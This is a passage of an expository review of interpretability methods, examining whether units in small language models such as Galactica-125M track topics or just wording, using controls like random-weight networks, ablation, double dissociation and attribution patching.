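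For the 2023 study, stricter tests could be ranked roughly as follows, with the easiest first:

| Test prompts | What changes | What success would make less likely |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts from the same list (the 2023 test) | The individual prompts | The template depends on a few particular prompts |
| Prompts from another writer | Style and favourite phrases | It depends on GPT-4's habits |
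| Another format, such as abstracts or exam questions | Length and form | It depends on short requests |
| Another language | Almost all the words | It works by counting familiar words |
| A subfield missing from the template prompts | The objects and facts discussed | It is a collection of narrower subjects |

The order is debatable, particularly for the last two. Translating a prompt about mass extinctions into French changes more of the vocabulary than switching to a new subfield, but it leaves the subtopic the same. Galactica-125M might also fail that test because it handles French poorly. A new subfield is the most direct test of whether the units respond to paleontology as a whole. One could build the template from prompts about fossilization and extinctions and test it on prompts about ancient environments. The existing prompts might be enough for this, since the original request to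 GPT-4 listed the subtopics.

It would be best to run each test in both directions. Kaplan and colleagues describe a study in which a classifier trained on imagined actions could identify real ones, but one trained on real actions could not identify imagined ones. A researcher who tried only one direction could have misjudged how similar the two were.

### Detecting errors across domains

No one seems to have run this full series of tests on topic networks. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) used a similar design on a larger scale to study neurons that predict hallucinations (fluent but false statements). They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of six domains, and scored every feed-forward neuron by how strongly it contributed to its layer's output. For each domain, they then trained a classifier to predict from these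 scores whether an answer was wrong. The training method gives most neurons a weight of zero, so each classifier uses only a few of them.

They tested every classifier on every domain. The table shows the results averaged over the five models. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
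|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

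Classifiers averaged 0.783 on new questions from their own domain and 0.563 on other domains. The gap appeared in all five models, ranging from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains have different sets of hallucination neurons, and that a detector must be trained separately for each domain. If they are right, the warning system that Nencka and colleagues suggested might also need a separate network for each subject.

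However, the domains differ in answer format as well as subject. The general questions require a free-text answer, while the legal and science questions are multiple choice. The financial questions have three possible answers, and the moral and code questions have two. Classifiers transfer best between legal and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both involve structured reasoning, but the shared multiple-choice format could explain the result just as well. Moral and code questions also share a format and show little transfer, but this is only weak evidence against the format explanation because the code classifiers barely worked even on code.

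Some transfers were worse than chance. In Nemotron-Mini-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong answers. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence that the same neurons can predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that some neurons track the answer "yes". If the model answers "yes" too often about code and too rarely about morality, those neurons will predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions. The test also used only 66 moral questions for that model.

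Failed transfer doesn't prove that the domains use different neurons, because a classifier can also fail when the same neurons need different weights. Nor does successful identification prove that topics use different neurons. The selection of neurons was also rather unstable, with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.467 when Vaddi and Vaddi retrained classifiers on the same domain with different random seeds.

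Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, obtained better transfer with three sets of questions that all call for open-ended answers: one on general trivia, one on biomedicine, and one made up of questions people had asked on the web. A classifier trained on any one set predicted Gemma 3 4B's errors on the other two better than chance. This fits the idea that answer format explains part of the earlier failure, although Cavus and colleagues also used a different model and kept only questions that it answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none.

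Cavus and colleagues' classifiers for biomedical and web questions had no neurons in common, yet each worked to some extent on the other's questions. They found that correlations between neurons probably explain this. Across the three sets of questions, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the training method may keep one and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

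## Topic or wording: what the units respond to

Prompts about paleontology tend to contain the word "fossil". GPT-4 wrote all of these prompts and Galactica-125M continued them, so certain words and phrases probably appeared in every run. A unit that responds to those words would be active across paleontology runs, stay mostly inactive for political science, and help identify a held-out run. It would pass all three tests even if it carried no information about paleontology beyond the vocabulary.

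A program that counts words would probably pass the held-out test too. For each topic, it could list the words that are more common in the topic prompts of four runs than in the baseline prompts, then assign each held-out experiment to the topic whose list matches the most words. Prompts about fossils, X-rays and parliaments use such different words that ten prompts should be enough. The program might also reproduce the overlap between related fields, since medical imaging and pathology share words like "tissue" and "tumour", and paleontology and archeology share "dating" and "excavation". Nencka and colleagues did not run such a program, so we can't tell whether the units identify a topic any better than word counts do.

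### The limit on repeated words

The one safeguard was an instruction to GPT-4 not to use any word more than ten times in 100 prompts. If GPT-4 followed it, a unit that responds to only one word would almost never enter a template, because a unit has to respond to at least three of a run's ten topic prompts to pass the threshold. Suppose "fossil" appears in ten of the 100 prompts and each run takes ten prompts at random. Only about 6 per cent of runs would then contain the word in three or more prompts.

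But the limit applies only to single words. "Fossil", "fossils", "fossilized", "fossilization" and "fossiliferous" could each appear ten times, so together they could appear in half of the prompts. About 95 per cent of runs would then include at least three prompts with one of these words. A unit could also respond to a wider group of words that tend to occur together, such as "trilobite", "sediment" and "Jurassic", even if none of them is frequent.

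It's also unclear whether GPT-4 followed the instruction. Taken literally, the instruction covers words like "of" and "the", which are hard to avoid in 100 prompts, and Nencka and colleagues don't report checking the word counts.

The limit also doesn't cover the text that Galactica-125M generated, although the researchers recorded the values during generation. If the model wrote "the fossil record" after half of the paleontology prompts, units that respond to those words would be active however varied the prompts were. Some of the units are next-token scores, which would reflect such likely continuations even more directly. Nencka and colleagues mention that defining the blocks by labelling the model's output instead of its prompts might produce different networks. Comparing the two sets of networks would give some idea of how much the generated words contribute.

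### What "recruited by a domain" could mean

The objection is strong partly because "the paleontology network" is ambiguous. Units might respond to paleontology prompts because they track the field's words, or because they represent the subject of ancient life, however it is expressed. They might also help retrieve facts, such as when the trilobites died out, or help with reasoning, such as working out which of two rock layers is older.

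These possibilities lead to different predictions about new prompts:

| If the units... | Paraphrase without technical terms | Same words in another subject | Translation | Question the model can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track words | Response falls | Response stays | Response falls | Response stays |
| Represent the subject | Stays | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| Retrieve facts | Stays if the model still finds the fact | Falls | Stays if the model finds the fact in that language | Probably falls |
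| Reason in the field | Stays if the question needs the same inference | Falls, unless that subject needs similar inferences | Stays if the model can follow the question | Depends on whether the model attempts the inference |

The predictions are clearest for words and subject matter. Results from unanswerable questions are harder to interpret, because a failed attempt to retrieve a fact might activate the same units as a successful one. To separate retrieval from reasoning, a researcher could compare questions that ask for one fact with questions in the same field that take several steps to answer. The 2023 study is poorly suited to finding units for reasoning, since a very small model can do little reasoning in ten tokens.

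The French for "trilobite" is also "trilobite", so translating the text into a language with a different script would better test whether the units respond to topic or wording, provided the model handles that language well.

The division between topic and wording may also be too simple. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examines two methods for locating and editing facts in language models and concludes that the feed-forward parts store complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns often make linguistic sense, but the information in them does not fit standard linguistic or factual categories. If that is right, many units may do something between tracking words and retrieving facts.

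### A matched set of four prompts

The grammar study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues could keep wording almost constant, because changing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical. Changing one word rarely turns a sentence about fossils into a sentence about parliament. A researcher can still vary the words and the subject separately, though, as in this set:

| Prompt | Subject | Fossil words | Word unit | Subject unit | Combination unit |
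|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The trilobite fossils stop at this layer, which marks a mass extinction. | Paleontology | Yes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2. The sea creatures whose shapes are pressed into the rock are missing above this line because they all died. | Paleontology | No | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 3. The fax machine is a fossil, and the layer of managers who use this trilobite faces mass extinction. | Office life | Yes | 7 | 1 | 0 |
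| 4. The fax machine is out of date, and the older managers who still use it will soon retire. | Office life | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three columns give invented values for three units. Two averages summarize each unit:

word effect = (prompt 1 + prompt 3)/2 − (prompt 2 + prompt 4)/2

subject effect = (prompt 1 + prompt 2)/2 − (prompt 3 + prompt 4)/2

The word unit has a word effect of 7 and a subject effect of 1, and the subject unit has the reverse. The combination unit has 4 for both because it responds only when the words and the subject occur together. It might respond to "fossil" used literally.

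The 2023 study in effect compared prompts like the first with prompts like the fourth. All three units rise by 8 in that comparison, so repeating it any number of times would not distinguish them.

One set of four prompts would not be enough, since an accident of wording in any of them could produce these numbers. A reliable test would need many sets, with prompts of similar length. It would also help to end every prompt with the same words, such as "This means that", and then feed the model the same ten tokens instead of letting it write its own. The readings would then come from identical tokens, and only the earlier text would differ.

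Topic and wording still can't be separated perfectly, because any text about paleontology has to contain some words connected to ancient life. The second prompt contains "creatures" and "rock", so a unit that tracks a broad enough vocabulary could respond to it. The third uses a metaphor, and the model may well compute something about real fossils when it processes the metaphor.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used this kind of design with single words. They took 407 English nouns and verbs that have at least two quite different meanings, such as "bank", and found sentences in which human annotators had labelled the word's meaning. They then compared feed-forward neuron values between pairs of sentences that shared the word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning (through a synonym), or neither.

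In all nine models, with 110 million to 70 billion weights, sharing only the word made the values more similar than sharing only the meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning, on a scale where 1 means that the values form identical patterns. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated

lexical ratio = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

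A positive ratio means the word contributes more than the meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.29 between the early and late layers but stayed above zero throughout. That version of GPT-2 has as many layers and feed-forward neurons as Galactica-125M.

This result gives the wording objection some support, but it doesn't carry over directly to the 2023 study. Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the neurons at the ambiguous word, where its form should matter most. Most readings in the 2023 study come from later tokens, where the model may have already combined the words into something closer to a subject. The falling ratio also suggests that any units for subjects in Galactica-125M are more likely to be in its later layers.

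Translations also provide some evidence, although it is hard to assess. In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) reports sets of neurons for topics such as ecology and politics in Qwen3.8-27B. Texts in Chinese, Spanish, Russian and French activated a topic's neurons about as similarly as another English text did, while the match for Japanese was a little weaker. Units that track particular words should not respond this similarly across languages. But Nordfors does not disclose how the neurons were mapped. If they were chosen using texts in several languages, the method may have favoured neurons that respond in all of them.

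### The same experiment on an untrained network

Another control tests how much of the result depends on training. The researcher keeps the architecture of Galactica-125M but replaces its weights with random numbers, then repeats the analysis with the same prompts, threshold and templates. The random network would write gibberish, so it should process the text that the trained model generated. If it also has reproducible, distinct and predictive "topic networks", then finding such networks in the trained model can't show that the model has learned anything about the topics.

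A language model with random weights can still produce topic networks because it treats its input consistently. It assigns each token in its vocabulary a list of random numbers, and "fossil" gets the same list every time it appears. The later layers then apply the same calculation to it in every prompt.

When the random weights are small, attention also spreads almost evenly over the preceding tokens. A unit's value in an early layer is then roughly

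value ≈ [s(token 1) + s(token 2) + … + s(token n)] / n

where s is a fixed random score that this unit gives to each token. For one unit, the scores for "fossil", "extinct" and "sediment" may all happen to be high. That unit will have a higher average on paleontology prompts, and it will do so in every run in which those words recur. With 259,744 units, some are likely to have such a combination. The random network thus works much like the program that counts words.

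Earlier work found that random word vectors can be used to classify sentences and predict brain recordings better than chance. *No Training Required* (2019) represented sentences using random vectors for the words and trained only a simple classifier on the result. In one version, the classifier distinguished subjective from objective sentences with 80.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Word vectors from a trained system raised the best score on this task by only six points. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports that every untrained model it tested, including one made up only of random word vectors, predicted fMRI signals better than chance.

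Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether consistent word vectors cause this kind of effect. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model described each feature in words, and the score measured how well a language model could use the description to predict which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

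Scores fell close to chance in a version that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network can therefore produce features that look meaningful, but only if the same token always gets the same vector.

Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random networks generally continued to respond to only one or a few. A similar check would be useful for the 2023 study. Units that represent paleontology should respond to much of its vocabulary, including words that were not in the prompts used to select them.

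An untrained Galactica-125M might do worse on the held-out test than this evidence suggests because of the limit on repeated words. In a random network, "trilobite" and "ammonite" are no more alike than "trilobite" and "parliament", so the network can benefit only from tokens that recur. If it failed the test and the trained model passed, exact repetition could not explain the trained model's success. But that success could still depend on learned associations between words, such as a tendency to treat "trilobite" and "ammonite" alike because they occur in similar sentences.

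Trained units detect some properties better than untrained units do. *DeepBase* (2018) compared 1,000 units in a trained network with 1,000 in an untrained one. The untrained units identified full stops well but were poor at identifying nearly all higher-level features, such as noun and verb phrases. A field of knowledge may fall between these two kinds of feature, because it is abstract but a handful of words can reveal it.

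### The dead salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, makes this control a general rule. It asks researchers to test alternative explanations, including the possibility that a network with the same architecture but random weights would give an equally good result.

The opening demonstration applied two common methods to a randomly initialized BERT, which had learned nothing about language. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its values over each sentence. Some patterns in these values correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at p < 0.05 without correction for the number of tests. A simple classifier also predicted the reviewer's opinion better than chance.

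The researchers expect a correction for multiple tests to remove the correlations. The 2023 study already used a strict correction, which protects it against this simpler form of the problem. However, the correction would not remove an effect that is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

To detect such cases, the paper proposes choosing a score, calculating it for the trained network and for many random ones, and taking

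p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100, it is about 0.01.

The result for topic networks would depend heavily on the choice of score. If Nencka and colleagues used the number of topics identified in the held-out run as the score, and every random network also identified all five, p would be 1 even if the trained model separated the topics much more clearly. The difference between same-topic and different-topic Dice overlap would be a better score because it is less likely to reach its maximum.

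The paper reports three experiments with 100 random networks each:

| What a classifier or regression predicted | Result without the control | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review was positive, from BERT | Every layer was far better than guessing | No layer was significantly better |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Every layer contained usable information | Only the middle layers were significantly better |
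| The coordinates of places, from Pythia-160M | The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation | The final layers were clearly better |

In the last experiment, the random networks kept the trained word vectors, and only the later layers had random weights. Passing the vectors through those layers reduced the explained variation to about 38 per cent. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but much of the "map" is already present in the word vectors.

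The same choice arises for Galactica-125M. Randomizing all the weights would show what token identity alone can produce. The trained word vectors may already place "trilobite" near "ammonite", so keeping them and randomizing only the later layers would show what those layers add. Nencka and colleagues could have run both versions on their small server.

The paper also sorts failures of interpretability into four types, all of which apply to the 2023 study to some extent. *Estimation error* means that a result changes with the sample or the settings. The correction for multiple tests removes one source of this error, but each run still has only ten topic prompts, and the researchers report a single held-out run. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. A regression with one on-off variable can fit an active unit badly, because most of the unit's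 variation may be unrelated to the switch between topic and baseline.

The other two types matter more here. *Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. For example, if a study includes only the first and fourth prompts of the matched set, its results fit a word unit and a subject unit equally well. The paper treats this as the deepest problem, and better statistics won't solve it without new kinds of data. There is also a *mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim*, because the regression measures a difference between two sets of prompts, while the conclusion is about a field of knowledge.

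The paper calls passing a test against random networks "a low bar", and failing it does not mean that the trained network lacks the information. In the experiment on parts of speech, much of the information was available from the words themselves and remained after the random layers, so the useful measure is how much the trained network adds. If the topic networks of a random Galactica-125M were just as good as those of the trained model, the three comparisons would not be evidence that the trained model represents paleontology, though it still might.

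### Domain signals in larger models

In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a question's domain in four models with 2 to 7 billion weights: Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The domains were mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. The first test used 5,000 questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and 5,000 samples from specialized collections.

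They recorded the output of every layer at the last token of each question, before the model generated anything. They then calculated the standard deviation of all the values in each layer, rather than identifying active units. This gave each question a curve with one number per layer. Curves for questions from the same domain tended to cluster in all four models, though less clearly in Llama2-7B. DeBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than generate it, showed no clear pattern.

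Hipolito Garcia and colleagues tested whether the curves depended on the style of the prompts by using 12 sets of questions from medicine, mathematics and law, with different instructions and formats. In Phi-3-mini, the curves varied in the early layers, especially for law, but became stable from about layer 16 of 32. The researchers conclude that the later layers represent the domain rather than superficial features of the text.

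The test does not fully support that conclusion. Replacing "Q:" with "Answer the following question" changes the style of a medical question but keeps its medical words. The test makes it less likely that the curves depend on a particular template, but a unit or layer that tracks vocabulary could easily pass it. The researchers also report no comparison with an untrained model.

Mathematics and biomedicine had similar curves, most noticeably in Gemma-2B. Hipolito Garcia and colleagues attribute this to structured, logical reasoning in both fields, in contrast to the more interpretive reasoning in law and the humanities. The questions could also differ in simpler ways, such as length or style. Law and history questions in MMLU often include long passages, which might affect how widely the values spread.

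Similar curves don't show that two domains share units. Two layers can have the same standard deviation even if different units have the high values. The overlap between mathematics and biomedicine therefore differs from the overlap in the 2023 study, where medical imaging and pathology shared individual units.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the layer outputs to choose between versions of Phi-3-mini, some of which had extra training in a particular field. Over six sets of questions, this gave an average accuracy of 39.5 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent for always using the version assigned to the question's domain. A classifier that used the text directly reached 35.0 per cent.

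The gain came largely from mathematics, which makes it doubtful evidence that the layer outputs contain more about the domain than the words do. On one set of school-level problems, accuracy was 40 per cent with the assigned version and 56 per cent with the classifier. If the assigned version was the one with extra training in mathematics, as the description implies, the classifier could improve on it only by sending some of the problems to other versions. In that case, the classifier may have detected something useful about those problems, but it did not do better by recognizing them as mathematics.

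## Whether the model uses the units that respond

Some units in a language model may respond to a topic without affecting what the model writes. A unit's value could rise for every prompt about fossils, in any wording, and the model might still write exactly the same text if the unit were removed.

A unit can respond strongly to a topic and still have little effect on the output, because most units affect the output only through later layers. Those layers multiply the unit's value by weights, so a large response has little effect if the weights are near zero or the unit's effects cancel out, while a small response can have a large effect if the weights are large. The size of a unit's response to paleontology is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to what the model writes about paleontology.

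Nencka and colleagues recorded the units' values but never changed one to see what would happen, so their results can't show which units contribute.

### Switching units off

A researcher can test whether units contribute by ablating them. This means overriding their values while the model otherwise runs as usual, then measuring what the model can no longer do. The result depends partly on the replacement values.

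Suppose a unit's activation averages 50 on baseline prompts and 52 on paleontology prompts. Zero ablation sets it to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a large collection of text, perhaps 50. Replacement, also called activation patching, sets it to the value it has on a closely matched prompt.

This unit's response to paleontology is only 2, but zero ablation changes its value by 52. Later layers have weights suited to a value near 50, so the change could damage the model's writing on every subject. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn that after zero ablation, researchers can't tell whether a unit was important or whether the model received values it never normally has. They consider mean ablation less harmful, though it can also produce unusual values. They prefer replacement because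 the values come from real text.

Replacement also has a drawback, because it can give the model misleading information. If the prompt is "The keys on the table" and the new values come from "The key on the table", the change pushes the model towards "is" instead of "are". A drop in accuracy then shows that the units carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, but the drop may be larger than if the model had only lost that information.

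With any of these methods, the researcher should also ablate the same number of randomly chosen units, because a model may get worse at a task whichever units it loses. Ideally, the random units come from the same layers and have values of similar size.

Units may still contribute even if ablating them causes no damage. When other units carry the same information, as Cavus and colleagues found for hallucination neurons, the model may perform just as well without the ablated ones.

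### Double dissociation

Even a good random control leaves open whether the units contribute to one topic or to many. For that, the researcher has to test at least two sets of units on at least two topics. The table shows an invented result, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Ablated units | Loss on paleontology questions | Loss on political science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Paleontology network | 30 | 5 |
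| Political science network | 4 | 25 |

The first row alone would show a single dissociation, which could arise because the paleontology questions are harder and any damage to the model affects them first. The second row makes that explanation unlikely because a different ablation has the opposite effect. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in people with brain injuries.

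A double dissociation doesn't require the two sets of units to be completely separate. In the table, each network also contributes a little to the other topic. Like selectivity, a double dissociation is a matter of degree, but it concerns what the units do rather than how strongly they respond.

### Units for language

The best-known ablation study of this kind, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), is about language in general. It applies a localizer that brain researchers use to find the areas involved in language. Damage limited to those areas severely impairs people's language but leaves their arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

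The localizer has 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve invented words. The researchers recorded the output of every layer and scored each unit by its t-value, a ratio much like z in the 2023 study. They selected the one per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences. In a model like LLaMA-3-8B, with 32 layers of 4,096 units, this is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

Removing those units severely damaged the models' language. Before any units were removed, five models completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B just repeated the word "fool". With random units removed, four of the five still gave the usual ending, and Gemma-2B wrote about a lamb instead of a dog.

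Across ten models, removing 0.125 per cent of the units lowered scores on three collections of language tests by about 0.8 standard deviations. Removing the same number of random units lowered them by 0.1. Scores fell much more on tests of whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether it is positive or negative, than on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

Hanna and colleagues think there may be a less interesting explanation. Language models contain a few outlier units with values up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Just rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. If the localizer selected these outliers, setting them to zero would destroy the model's language even if they had no specific role in language.

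A comparison with random units doesn't rule this out. If a model has ten outliers, a random one per cent of its units will miss all of them about 90 per cent of the time. Hanna and colleagues also say that the localizer tends to select outliers because their values are large. This part of the argument is weaker, because multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 doesn't change its t-value. An outlier has to respond consistently to sentences to be selected, though some may well do so. They base the objection on earlier findings about outliers. Repeating the ablation without the outliers would test it, as would comparing the language units with random units whose values are similarly large.

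### Units for social reasoning and mathematics

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for social reasoning and for demanding tasks such as mathematics. Removing the selected units did significantly more damage than removing random ones in four of ten models for social reasoning and in three of ten for demanding tasks.

Two of the same researchers took part in a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025). The team tested eleven language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. Their social localizer compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and their mathematical localizer compared hard sums with easy ones. They set the top one per cent of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing random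 units and from zeroing the units with the lowest activation.

The top units were no more important than the controls. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, removing the units with the lowest activation hurt performance significantly more than removing the top units. On all three social tests, removing the mathematical units hurt performance more than removing the social units. If the localizers had found separate units for the two abilities, removing the social units should have hurt more on these tests.

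The damage from zeroing the "lowest" units is odd, because setting a unit to zero has little effect if its value is already near zero. However, a layer's output can be negative, so some of these units may have had large negative values. That would make them a poor control, but it wouldn't explain why zeroing random units did about as much damage as zeroing the top ones.

The small number of stories may be part of the problem. A rule that selects the top one per cent always selects some units, even if no unit distinguishes the two kinds of story. With only 20 stories, many of the selected units may have had high scores by chance. Jamaa and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

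Tsvilodub and colleagues used 1,400 stories, and their localizers for theory of mind selected units that usually kept responding to new stories. They counted a unit among the top one per cent only if its response was also statistically significant. They ablated the selected units in 20 models and tested the models on theory of mind and on pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. As a control, they ablated an equal number of units that responded least to the difference between the stories.

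Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated that removing the social units reduced accuracy on theory of mind by 0.25 on the scale of their regression, averaged over all models and localizers. This was only 0.06 more than the loss from removing the control units (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.11). If the scale is log-odds, as is usual for such a regression, 0.25 is about six percentage points for a model that starts at 50 per cent, and 0.06 is about one and a half. Removing the control units, which barely distinguished the stories, therefore caused most of the same loss. The results for pragmatics were similar.

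Only three of the eight localizers produced this advantage over the control, and one of those only marginally. The evidence that the units are specific to social reasoning is also weak. Removing them didn't clearly harm two tests of general language ability, but the effect on those tests wasn't clearly smaller than the effect on pragmatics. With some localizers, removing the units hurt entity tracking (remembering which object is in which box, for example) about as much as it hurt theory of mind. Following a story about a man whose keys have moved also requires remembering where the keys are, so some of the "social" units may be keeping track of objects.

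The larger study thus supports the view that these localizers can find units that contribute, but it doesn't show a double dissociation.

### Different measures of importance

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they selected feed-forward neurons for each language, set them to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token in new sentences.

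The neurons were ranked by value times gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes with that value. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed performance in Chinese more than in English in all 17 models. Removing the English neurons harmed performance in English significantly more than in Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

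In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the English neurons even seemed to harm Chinese more than English, though the difference wasn't statistically reliable. Perhaps Chinese is easier to disrupt in that model. Wu and colleagues also tested whether the choice of neurons made a difference overall. They calculated how much more removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese than English, and how much more removing the English neurons harmed English than Chinese, then added the two differences. The sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, which shows that the two sets of neurons do different things, even in models where one set fails the test on its own.

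Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons in nine models by how differently they responded to the two languages, ignoring the gradient. With this ranking, the effect was significant in seven models for each language, so the apparent advantage of Chinese disappeared. The choice of ranking therefore changed the conclusion about which language has its own neurons.

The regression in the 2023 study, like the ranking by response, does not account for each unit's effect on the output. A ranking that did might put quite different units in the paleontology network, and perhaps change which topics share the most units.

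### Attribution patching

The most extensive evidence for separate sets of contributing neurons comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They selected neurons by attribution patching, which quickly estimates how replacing each neuron's activation would change the model's output.

The method requires pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers, such as "The keys on the table", which calls for "are", and "The key on the table", which calls for "is". For neuron i, the attribution is

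attributionᵢ = (zᵢ on the original − zᵢ on the alternative) × ∇ᵢL

Here zᵢ is the neuron's value, and L is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the answer that would be right for the alternative prompt. The gradient ∇ᵢL is how much L changes for a small change in the neuron's value. The product estimates how much the neuron's response to the difference between the prompts helps the model choose the right answer.

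These invented neurons show why both factors are necessary:

| Neuron | Value after "keys" | Value after "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong response, no influence | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak response, strong influence | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Same value for both, strong influence | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

A localizer that measures only responses would pick the neuron in the top row, which responds to the topic but doesn't affect the model's output. Attribution patching picks the one in the middle because it estimates each neuron's effect on the output.

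The neuron in the bottom row has no attribution, but the model may still depend on it. It could help with any sentence that requires a verb, singular or plural. Attribution patching finds the neurons that account for the difference in the model's output between two versions of a problem, so it leaves out neurons that do the same thing in both.

The formula is approximate because it assumes that the effect of changing a neuron is proportional to the size of the change, but it saves a lot of computing. The largest model in the study has 88 layers of 28,672 feed-forward neurons, about 2.5 million in total, and testing them by actual replacement would take a separate run of the model for each neuron. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the neurons for a pair of prompts from a few calculations.

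### Four kinds of task in six large models

Han and colleagues wrote or adapted 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these four areas because neuroscientists have linked each to a different network in the human brain. The language tasks include subject–verb agreement and the plurals of invented words. The formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. One physical task is to predict whether an object will float or sink, and one social task is to say how someone feels after winning a competition.

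The six models had 24 to 123 billion weights. The researchers used a task with a model only if the model answered both versions of a problem correctly at least 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of the model's neurons by attribution, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

The average Jaccard overlap across the models was 12.9 per cent for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for two tasks of different kinds. Tasks of the same kind had the higher overlap in every model.

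To check whether the neurons contributed to performance, they used replacement to ablate the neurons selected for one task, then tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were of the same kind and 2.5 points when they were not. This is a stronger control than ablating random units, because every set contains neurons that matter for some task.

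| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Overlap, same kind | Overlap, other kinds | Points lost, same kind | Points lost, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The averages depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 comparisons between tasks of the same kind. If all four kinds counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. Nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic, and some of those differ only in whether the numbers appear as digits or words, so it's not surprising that they share neurons.

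Language and formal reasoning clearly show a double dissociation. Removing language neurons hardly affected the other tasks, and removing the neurons for other tasks hardly affected language. The difference for physical reasoning was smaller but significant in both directions. The difference for social reasoning had the same sign but was not significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). The localizer studies also had trouble finding units for social reasoning.

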